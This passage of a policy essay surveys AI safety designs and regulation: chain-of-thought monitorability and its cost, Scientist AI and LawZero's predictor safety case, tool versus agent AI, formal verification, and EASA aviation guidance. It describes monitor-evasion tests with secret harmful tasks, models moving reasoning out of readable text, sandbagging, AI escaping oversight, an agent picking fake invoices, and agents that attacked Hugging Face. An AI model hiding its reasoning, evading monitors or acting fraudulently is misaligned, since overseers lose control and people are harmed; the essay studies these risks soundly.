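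The proposal is voluntary, but a government could make it compulsory. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice already commits its signatories to send regulators a Model Report on each model. A depth figure would be a small addition to that report. Disclosure would have settled the factual part of the Astra dispute but would not have required OpenAI to change anything.

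Companies could also agree among themselves to keep reasoning readable. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that, "all else equal", developers "prefer architectures that require CoTs [chains of thought] for serial reasoning". That condition is seldom met, because developers adopt less readable designs when they are cheaper or perform better. A firmer pact might raise problems under competition law, since rivals would be agreeing not to use a cost-saving technique. By November, antitrust risk was enough of a concern that Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

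National law could impose penalties that a voluntary pact lacks. Democrats won majorities in both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, raising expectations of AI legislation, but on 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues still thought its form was unclear (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin sees signs that protection for AI whistleblowers might attract that much support. Although such a law would not mention architecture, it would make Redwood's scheme more credible, because the scheme relies on employees to expose false reports.

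An international agreement would cover developers that no single country can regulate. It would also be the hardest to verify, since inspectors would need a way to learn how foreign companies' models work.

### How much readable reasoning costs

The choice between these options depends on the "monitorability tax", the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses this term and compares the cost with the benefit to society.

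Suppose readable reasoning prevents $500 million of harm a year, including $50 million that the developer would have borne. If readable reasoning costs the developer $20 million a year, the developer will keep it out of self-interest. If it costs $200 million, society still gains, but the developer loses by keeping it, and loses more if its rivals don't keep theirs. Delaney and colleagues are concerned with this coordination problem. If readable reasoning costs $800 million, forcing the developer to keep it would do more harm than good.

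Within the middle range, a higher tax requires a stronger mechanism. A voluntary agreement may hold if companies gain little by breaking it. As the gain grows, penalties become necessary. If foreign rivals could use the cheaper design to take the market, a national rule may not hold without an international one.

For most of the short history of reasoning models, keeping their reasoning readable sacrificed almost no performance, because writing out the steps was what made them perform so well. This is an advantage over OpenAI's sparse models, which need enormous amounts of computing power. If The Information's report is right, though, OpenAI has now found it worthwhile to move some computation out of the text. The performance sacrifice could become large if someone learns to train latent-reasoning models well. That is difficult at present because models learn to reason largely from human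 writing, and no comparable store of examples exists for reasoning in a model's internal numbers.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability tests and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance before they need them. Both steps would be useful however large the tax turns out to be.

### Rules that might backfire

A regulator would be wrong to treat a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof of safety. Korbak and colleagues stress that such text is weak evidence when the model could have done the harmful part of the reasoning internally. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning. Monitoring works best against harms that require long written planning, and fewer harms will require it as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

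A poorly designed rule could even make a model's written reasoning less informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-run tests of legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). If a law required a minimum score on such tests, the easiest way to comply might be to train the model to write clear, respectable-looking reasoning, which would leave monitors reading text optimised for inspection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this kind of check as too weak to certify a design. For a similar reason, the Frontier Model Forum does not recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought, since they might be tempted to tidy the text up for the public.

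A better performance standard would test whether monitoring works. Redwood Research suggests giving a model an ordinary task together with a secret harmful one, and measuring how often it completes the harmful task without being caught. Testers would also train the model to evade the monitor, in case the model had been underperforming. A company could use any architecture, including one with loops, if its monitors still caught the model. It could also replace chain-of-thought monitoring with interpretability tools once those were good enough.

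A drawback of the monitoring test is that a model can fail it only after the developer has paid for training and wants to sell the model. Any doubt about the test then becomes an argument for releasing the model anyway. The test also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that examiners thought to include. A depth figure is available before training begins, so a regulator could use both measures. A large increase in depth would trigger closer scrutiny, and the model would have to pass the monitoring test before the company used it. An increase as small as Astra's might not trigger scrutiny, so the monitoring test would have to apply to every frontier model.

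Any such rule would also need a review date. Korbak and colleagues worry that an unconditional commitment to today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods. One example is process supervision, in which developers train the reasoning itself, which might improve models' behavior even if it made their reasoning somewhat less revealing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends preferring written reasoning only until interpretability offers similar insight. Readable reasoning might also fail before any replacement is ready, so Delaney and colleagues want outside researchers to start work now on ways to monitor and control the architectures that may come next.

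## Would AI that predicts but does not act be safer?

Reading a model's chain of thought may reveal that it is pursuing a goal it shouldn't. Another approach is to build AI that has no goals. A weather program, for example, calculates the chance of rain without aiming for any outcome. Some researchers want general-purpose AI to work the same way, answering questions about the world and leaving people to decide what to do.

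The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, launched the nonprofit LawZero to pursue it, with support that includes public research money. He and his colleagues blame unwanted goals on how developers train today's models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, much of it by people who lie, compete and want to stay alive. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which can encourage flattery or deception. Scientist AI would avoid both kinds of training.

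### How Scientist AI would work

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The weights follow Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ prior × probability of the data if the theory is true

The prior favours simple theories. Each extra bit (a single 0 or 1) needed to write a theory down halves its prior.

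Suppose fish are dying in a river below a factory. One theory is that warm water is killing them. Another is that a pollutant is killing them, and this theory takes two more bits to write down.

| Theory | Relative prior | Probability of the data | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| Pollutant | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2/3 |

Suppose someone asks whether a chemical filter would save the fish, and the pollutant theory has a 2/3 chance of being right and the other theory 1/3. If the filter has a 90% chance of working under the pollutant theory and a 15% chance under the other, the answer is 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15% = 65%. A network trained in the ordinary way might rely on the pollutant theory alone and answer 90%. Bengio and colleagues think such overconfidence is dangerous, because an action that is harmless under one plausible theory may be deadly under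 another.

Real questions have too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation. When the proposal appeared, researchers had tried the methods for doing this only on specialised theories short enough for a small network to generate.

Scientist AI would also treat its training text differently. If a web page says that a vaccine is dangerous, the system would record that the page's author wrote this, and separately estimate from all the evidence how likely the vaccine is to be dangerous. It would accept only things like direct measurements and mathematical proofs as facts. This is meant to let the system explain why people lie without learning to lie itself. It would also have no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next.

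### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person who is completely paralysed has none, however clever they are.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes over others, as when a chess program plays to win.
- **Intelligence** is knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

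The case for Scientist AI rests on the claim that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in order to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most disasters of that kind. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals, and it can only give probabilities.

An AI that only makes predictions can still affect events if people act on what it predicts. Suppose a bank's customers all follow a forecast of whether it will fail. If the forecast is 95%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it is 1%, they leave their money there and the bank survives. Either forecast would prove accurate, so a predictor designed only for accuracy could give either one, and its answer would determine whether the bank failed. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system about an imaginary world in which nobody sees its answer. In LawZero's later version,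 ordinary software around the predictor chooses between such forecasts, using written rules that people can inspect.

### The 2026 safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which LawZero published in July 2026, makes one for the predictor. The case rests on a condition called consequence-invariance, which means that training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people use its answers. The condition is strict enough that a company would break it by releasing two versions and keeping the one its customers preferred.

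The argument concerns harms that a single wrong answer could not cause, such as an AI gradually escaping human oversight. The predictor would have to give many wrong answers that all served the same plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the possible predictors would do this, and that training has no reason to seek them out. Their main theorem is:

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

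If all possible predictors were sorted by their training score before training began, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones at any score. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10 million.

Those figures are invented, and according to the safety case, nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether R and C are both small.

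To show why R might be tiny, the paper describes a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that could harm its users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 people. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. But a neural network's mistakes are often related. A predictor that had never learned to recognise slow manipulation could make all 10,000 for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not assume independence, but without that assumption they have no figure for R.

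LawZero's summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The case also measures safety against the available evidence, which may be incomplete. If no data suggest that a new chemical is toxic, even an honest predictor could approve its release.

The safety case reports no experiments. It describes what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. It proposes a test in which researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones. The test could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

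The paper also does not measure a capability penalty, whereas OpenAI and Guide Labs did for their interpretable models. It argues that a predictor could match an ordinary language model's abilities with the same architecture, data and computing power. LawZero goes further and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, many customers want AI to do work for them, and an accurate prediction only helps them decide what to do.

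### Using a predictor to block harmful actions

Bengio expects companies to build agents anyway, so he also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail. *Introducing LawZero* describes the basic rule, which is to reject an agent's proposed action if the predictor rates it as likely to cause harm. In the short term, LawZero planned to adapt an existing frontier model for this job while it worked on training a predictor from scratch.

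Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. An agent proposes to delete some old medical records, and the predictor estimates a 1 in 50 chance of serious harm, so the software blocks the deletion. The agent then proposes to send a routine appointment reminder. The predictor estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is below the limit, so the software allows the reminder to be sent.

A limit that sounds strict for one action can be loose for a million. If every action came just under the limit, the expected number of harms would be

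1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

Most actions would probably be much safer than that, but the rule does not require it. The calculation also assumes that the estimates are right, and if the true risks were ten times higher, the rule would permit up to 10,000 expected harms. A limit of one in a million would reduce the expected harms to one if the estimates were accurate, but checking such small probabilities would require observing many millions of actions. A regulator would therefore have to consider how often a system acts as well as how risky each action is.

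The 2026 safety case uses a more refined rule, which compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures risk as odds, the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The software withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of these odds by a set amount or more. If that amount is 0.01, an answer that raises the odds by 1% just passes.

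Small increases in risk can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds of the same disaster by 1%, and the increases compounded, the odds would grow about 21,000-fold (1.01^1,000). A one-in-a-million risk would become roughly 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a separate limit for the whole period of use. One way to enforce it would be a risk budget that each answer partly uses up. They leave the details to future work.

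Blocking an action also has to be safe. If an AI controls a hospital ventilator, refusing to let it act could kill the patient. Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. A company with a frontier agent would therefore have to pay for a frontier predictor too.

### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, focuses more on what a system can do than on how developers train it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that do not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Broadly, autonomy is how far a system acts without human decisions, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them.

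Aguirre worries least about systems that have only one of three properties: autonomy (a bot that bids in auctions), generality (a small language model) or high capability (AlphaGo, the Go-playing program). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would take major efforts to manage. He would not allow anyone to build a system with all three until they could guarantee its safety. To the extent that any system is autonomous, he wants a figure for its probability of failure and a good reason to believe it.

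Bengio proposes a way to build one kind of AI, while Aguirre proposes a limit on many kinds. Aguirre's test would allow an opaque transformer, or an agent that pursued goals in one narrow field. A finished Scientist AI would be general and highly capable but not autonomous, so it would pass the test and still belong to the riskier group. Aguirre has also proposed a liability scheme based on the same three properties of generality, capability and autonomy.

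A regulator could easily apply the test to AlphaGo but would struggle to apply it to a coding assistant. The assistant might become slightly more autonomous, general and capable with each update, with no obvious point where it stopped being a tool.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that people would not be content with tools. His first reason was economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, speeding up the software can't make the whole system more than twice as fast unless the person is also removed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, Branwen wrote, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

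His second reason was that agents would be better than tools even at answering questions. An agent can choose what data to collect, which tools to use and how long to think about a problem. It can also choose to take no other action and just give an answer, so in principle it can always match a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the best plan may be one that the tool carries out itself.

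The economic prediction has held up well. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues already described the leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says companies build agents because users want them. By July 2026, OpenAI was confident enough in its agents to run the large groups of them that later attacked Hugging Face. Even LawZero is moving toward agents. It says its current research includes agentic extensions of Scientist AI, and Bengio hopes the predictor will become a foundation for safe agents.

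Developers made these choices when little stopped them from building agents, so their behaviour shows what they prefer but not how much they would lose under a rule that restricted agents. Branwen accepted that regulation or fear of disasters could slow or stop adoption, though he thought the pressure to adopt agents would remain.

Some evidence also supports his second prediction. Developers made language models better at hard problems by rewarding them for correct answers, a method that also trains agents. But those models first learned from a fixed collection of text, and they can solve mathematics problems without access to outside systems such as bank accounts. The success of reward-based training is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a system must act in the world to become intelligent.

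Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer to the point about choosing data. Scientist AI could rank possible experiments by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty between rival theories, and scientists would then carry out the best ones. This keeps much of the benefit of choosing data, but the work can go no faster than scientists can run the experiments. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without fully general agents, but thinks humanity can wait for the extra benefits and might not survive a mistake.

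### Defining an agent in law

The scaffolding that turns a pure predictor into an agent can be a short program that repeats four steps:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal.
3. Carry out the likeliest.
4. Add the result to the next question.

Suppose the goal is to raise £10,000 by Friday, and the predictor gives selling a car a 40% chance of success and sending customers fake invoices a 70% chance. Even if both estimates are accurate, a program that carries out the option most likely to succeed will send the invoices. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea of tool AI and whom Branwen quotes, distinguished a tool, which calculates the best action and shows it to the user, from an agent, which also carries it out. This program differs from a tool only in the one line of code that carries out the action.

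A law that applied only to models would therefore classify the predictor as safe and miss the fraud. A law that applied to whole systems would catch it, but would need to define an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that agents observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, which could describe a thermostat. Their more exact test of goal-directedness is whether a system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. By that test, a classifier that gives one category twice the weight of another has a preference, so a cancer-screening program trained to put extra weight on not missing tumours might count as goal-directed.

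Lawmakers could regulate training instead and forbid developers to reward models for the effects of their answers. Such a rule would ban the methods behind most of today's leading chatbots. It would also be hard to enforce, because the 2026 safety case says consequence-invariance is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour. Inspecting the finished design would not show whether a developer had complied either, since Scientist AI could use the same architecture as an ordinary language model. Inspectors would need reliable records of how the company trained the model and chose which version to release.

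Regulators could instead require a person to approve every action, but someone who approves 600 actions an hour has six seconds for each. Branwen saw signs that operational pressure was already leading the people who oversaw American military drones to give approval with little scrutiny.

Bengio and LawZero's main reply is that a predictor would at least make agency visible. An ordinary agent may have a goal hidden in billions of weights, whereas the short program's goal is written in code that an inspector can read. They don't claim that a predictor would stay harmless whatever people did with it, but a guardrail could stop the fake invoices if the company kept the predictor on its own servers and checked every request. If the company published the weights, however, a user could run the predictor without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot prevent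 this, and they also call for legislation and international treaties.

Affordances are probably the easiest of the three pillars to regulate. An inspector can check whether software can spend money, send messages or run code without approval, and does not need to know whether it has goals. A limit on these permissions would cover both the invoice program and an agent built on an ordinary transformer, but it would also cover an internet-connected thermostat and a great deal of harmless office software. The law could avoid this by applying only to systems that are also general and highly capable, as Aguirre's test suggests, but regulators would then need a way to measure generality and capability.

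## Can an AI system be proved safe?

Bengio's guardrail would rely on a predictor's estimate of how dangerous an action is, and the estimate could be wrong. A stricter guardrail would allow an action only if it came with a mathematical proof of safety. Engineers already use machine-checked proofs, a method called formal verification, for chip designs and some aircraft controllers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and 14 colleagues, proposed making powerful AI meet a similar standard. It argues that tests alone cannot give enough confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release.

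### The three parts of a guarantee

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose an AI controls a tank in a chemical plant, and the tank may burst if the pressure exceeds 10 bar. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the tank. It might include a rule that the pressure rises by 0.5 to 0.7 bar for every minute a valve is open. The safety specification defines acceptable results, in this case a pressure that never exceeds 10 bar. The verifier works out whether an action meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that other people can check.

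If the pressure is 8 bar and the AI proposes opening the valve for two minutes, the highest possible pressure is

8 + 2 × 0.7 = 9.4 bar

so the verifier approves. Three minutes could bring the pressure to 10.1 bar, so the verifier would reject that. It doesn't need to know the exact rate, only the range.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest dealing with human behaviour in a similar way. The world model would list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the AI's plan would have to be safe in every case. But a cautious list can rule out every useful plan. For example, a self-driving car could hardly move if its plan had to allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment.

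Engineers can build each part more or less rigorously, and the proposal grades the options. The table gives examples.

| Part | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | An opaque simulator trained on data | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | A rule in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | A formal rule, written by hand, for a broad safety property |
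| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Writing the specification is routine for a machine that must avoid collisions. It is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since people disagree about what counts as harm and the effect of advice depends on who follows it. If developers substituted something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, an AI that is good at meeting targets might reduce complaints without reducing harm, for instance by making it harder to complain.

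### Is proof the only way to control advanced AI?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), an earlier paper by two of the 17 authors, made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They expect hostile AI to find the weaknesses in anything that lacks a proof.

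Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would extend to physical equipment. Chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met agreed safety standards, and drones and DNA-making machines would have similar locks. The two researchers compare this to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy officials that a medicine is safe before selling it. Here the hardware would enforce the rule automatically.

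The two proposals would affect AI design differently. Dalrymple and colleagues would let developers build the AI at the centre of the system in any way, even as an ordinary transformer, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs are safe. Where nobody can prove that harm is impossible, they would accept a limit on its probability. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs people run will not be neural networks, because language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would help to discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite those methods as conventional software with a proof attached.

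A government that followed Dalrymple and colleagues would mainly regulate the software around a model, while one that followed Tegmark and Omohundro would try to replace the transformer in finished products.

### Proofs about the network itself

A proof might cover the neural network, the actions it proposes or the software it writes. Proofs about the network are the most direct, but so far they cover only modest properties. A common one is local robustness, which means small changes to a particular input do not change the answer. A proof might show that a camera system still recognises a certain photograph of a stop sign if every pixel becomes up to 1% brighter or darker. It would not cover a different photograph or a sign with a sticker on it.

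One way to prove such properties is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose input x is between 0.9 and 1.1, and input y is between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit calculates x + y, which must be between 1.3 and 1.7. Another calculates x − y, which must be between 0.3 and 0.7. The network then subtracts the second result from the first. Using only those ranges, the verifier concludes that the output is between

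1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4

In fact, (x + y) − (x − y) equals 2y, so the output is always between 0.8 and 1.2. The verifier's range is too wide because it does not account for both units using the same x. If safety required an output above 0.7, the network would be safe but this method could not prove it. The error tends to grow with the number of layers.

An exact method avoids this error but can take far too long. In many networks, each unit switches off when its input is negative, and the verifier may have to check every combination of on and off units. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 100 units have about 10^30. Practical tools rule out many combinations early, but large networks are still hard to verify.

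According to Longterm Wiki, an unsigned online reference, the most advanced verified networks are orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models, and the properties proved are limited ones such as local robustness. The comparison is rough and the source is weak, but specialists are also cautious. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), which sets out the aims of a British public research programme on verification, warns that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

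Ammann hopes to use certificates instead. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property. It is much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller always halves the gap between the tank's pressure and a target of 6 bar within a minute, without overshooting. The gap can serve as a certificate. Because it always shrinks, a tank that starts at 8 bar can never go above 8. For a complicated controller, an AI could search for a suitable quantity, and a simpler program would confirm that it always shrinks.

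Another option is to extract what the network has learned and discard the network. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes doing this with a network trained to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. The speaker called this a toy example. The proof also relied on an exact definition of addition, and most tasks people give language models have no such definition.

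### Proofs about actions and software

Checking one action can be much easier than checking the network that proposed it. In the tank example, the verifier does not examine the AI's internals. Tegmark and Omohundro would require even an inscrutable system to supply a proof with each action it recommends. But any such proof depends on a world model, and most actions have less predictable effects than opening a valve.

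Software is the most promising case because a program's surroundings can be mostly other software, which engineers can describe exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates a program from C, an older programming language, into Rust. The specification would require the new program to give the same results as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model would need to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker could do. People have proved much larger programs correct, including seL4, the core of an operating system, though Tegmark and Omohundro write that proving seL4 correct took "gargantuan effort".

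Software proofs depend on assumptions about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof also covers only the effects that its specification mentions. For example, a program proved never to crash could still send a message that crashes someone else's server.

### The gap between the model and the world

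Suppose a blocked pipe makes the pressure in the tank rise by 1.2 bar a minute, faster than the maximum rate in the world model. Opening the valve for two minutes would then bring the pressure to 10.4 bar, and the tank might burst. The proof contained no mistake, but it relied on a world model that didn't account for a blocked pipe.

Even a small chance of such an error can matter more than the proof. Suppose a proof limits the chance of serious harm to one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. In the worst case, harm is certain whenever the model is wrong, so the overall limit is

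0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001

or about 1%. That is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Improving the proof to one in a billion would leave the limit at about 1%, whereas cutting the chance of a wrong model to 0.1% would reduce it almost tenfold. The true risk may be lower, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But the proof cannot supply the 1% figure. Somebody has to estimate it from tests and experience, which are the kinds of evidence that the proof was supposed to improve on.

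The problem gets worse the longer a system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a system that takes n steps, with a chance of at most ε that the world model is wrong at each step. If the system provably meets its specification in the model, it will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an ε of one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000.

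The engineer Andrew Dickson focuses on this gap in his critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that certain bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

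Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. He argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, scientists would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from. He adds that a proof about a machine is of little use unless the owner knows that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. This would take continual physical inspections, which a customer using a chatbot over the internet cannot do.

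A reader who replied to Dickson's essay accepted some of his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro but thought he had misrepresented Dalrymple and colleagues. Their paper suggests DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce *certain* pathogens, which requires no simulation of a human body because the machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. This is a fair reply, but the idea loses much of its appeal if the proof covers only the viruses on a list, since Dickson was worried about new ones.

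Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the more general objection that the world is too complex to model. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, they wrote, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The calculation can also include the model's uncertainty, and monitoring software can switch to a safer backup when the assumptions fail. In the tank example, a sensor could close the valve when the pressure rose faster than 0.7 bar a minute. They also argued that if AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker because a proof of safety has to account for every weakness, while an attacker has to understand only one.

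Some sceptics doubt that proof could ever work for advanced AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are reliable in the conditions where AI operates. They concede that physics alone cannot settle questions such as whether a molecule is toxic, which depend on facts about human cells.

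Other critics mainly object to exaggerated claims. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he liked formal verification and favoured a mix of approaches, but thought many papers overstated what verification could do. Dickson expects verification to keep making cars and drones safer, but never to prove that they won't crash.

### When AI writes the proofs

Formal verification has been expensive mostly because specialists had to write the proofs. AI is taking over that work. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, in 2020, and that a system from Meta reached 82.6% two years later. Those percentages measure success at mathematics, not the cost of verifying a commercial product. By 2026, Ammann thought it was realistic to aim for large groups of AI agents that write verified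 software far faster than people could.

An AI doesn't have to be trustworthy to write proofs. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof. Making proofs easier to produce therefore reduces the capability penalty of verified software, and a developer who once had to choose between verification and speed may be able to have both.

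Checking a proof does not reveal whether the specification was right. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of patients by age, and specifies only that the ages in the output must never decrease. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification, so the AI could prove it correct and the checker would accept the proof. The company should also have required the output to contain the same patients as the input.

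That omission is easy to spot, but a specification for a hospital's entire computer system might run to thousands of lines. Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to rely more on specifications and assumptions, and she wants better tools for reviewing them. AI could help by suggesting cases that a specification leaves out. She also raises Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof refers to the system actually in use. An inspector would therefore spend less time on proofs and more on reading specifications, testing world models and examining equipment.

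### What Europe's aviation regulator accepts

Aviation is a useful comparison because its regulators already decide which kinds of AI they know how to assess. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helps decide what may fly in Europe. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) divides AI into levels by how much it does without people. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information in the background. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human involvement at the time.

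EASA has extended its guidance gradually to more kinds of AI and to higher levels.

| Document | Status | Kinds of AI covered | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02, March 2024 | Guidance | Machine learning | 2 |
| Rule proposal, November 2025 | Proposed specifications | Systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled examples | 2 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | 3 |

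Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and symbolic AI reasons from facts and rules that people can read. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the 2025 proposal left both for later, along with generative AI such as language models. In June 2026, EASA (2026) invited comments on the new draft until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the draft allows language models only under strict limits on how critical their tasks may be, and excludes artificial general intelligence because nobody can certify it at present.

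Even for the designs it covers, EASA does not expect a complete proof of safety. According to the blog post, EASA accepts in the draft that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within limits. A company would define the conditions in which its system is meant to work, then supply evidence about the training data and the system's performance in those conditions. For example, it might seek approval to use a runway-finding camera system only in daylight and clear weather. Software could then warn the crew when the aircraft left those conditions.

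A system that kept learning in flight would be hard to approve on this basis. EASA asks for control over a system's configuration and any changes to it, and warns that model updates can affect behaviour. If a system adjusted its own weights during a flight, it would no longer be the version that inspectors had examined. A company could avoid the problem by collecting data in flight, retraining the system on the ground and submitting the new version for assessment.

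Like the rule on credit refusals, this approach suits systems with a narrow job, because nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose language model to do.

EASA also has a more flexible policy for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. If the company relies on the output for safety without such a check, the tool must meet a standard that reflects the risk. An aircraft maker might therefore be able to use an opaque language model to write flight software if it independently verified all the code. This resembles the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues.

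## Could a legal mandate produce safer designs?

EASA examines the designs that companies bring to it. Technology forcing is more ambitious, because it requires a result that no existing design can achieve. Its leading example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter. Cars on the road today are 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), which credits the converter with most of the improvement.

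### Two decades of waiting

In 1951 A.J. Haagen-Smit, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, demonstrated that car exhaust was a major cause of smog in Southern California. By 1957 the carmakers' own researchers thought the most promising remedy was a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system whose coating turns harmful gases into harmless ones. They also warned against expecting converters on cars soon, partly because the lead in petrol ruined the coating.

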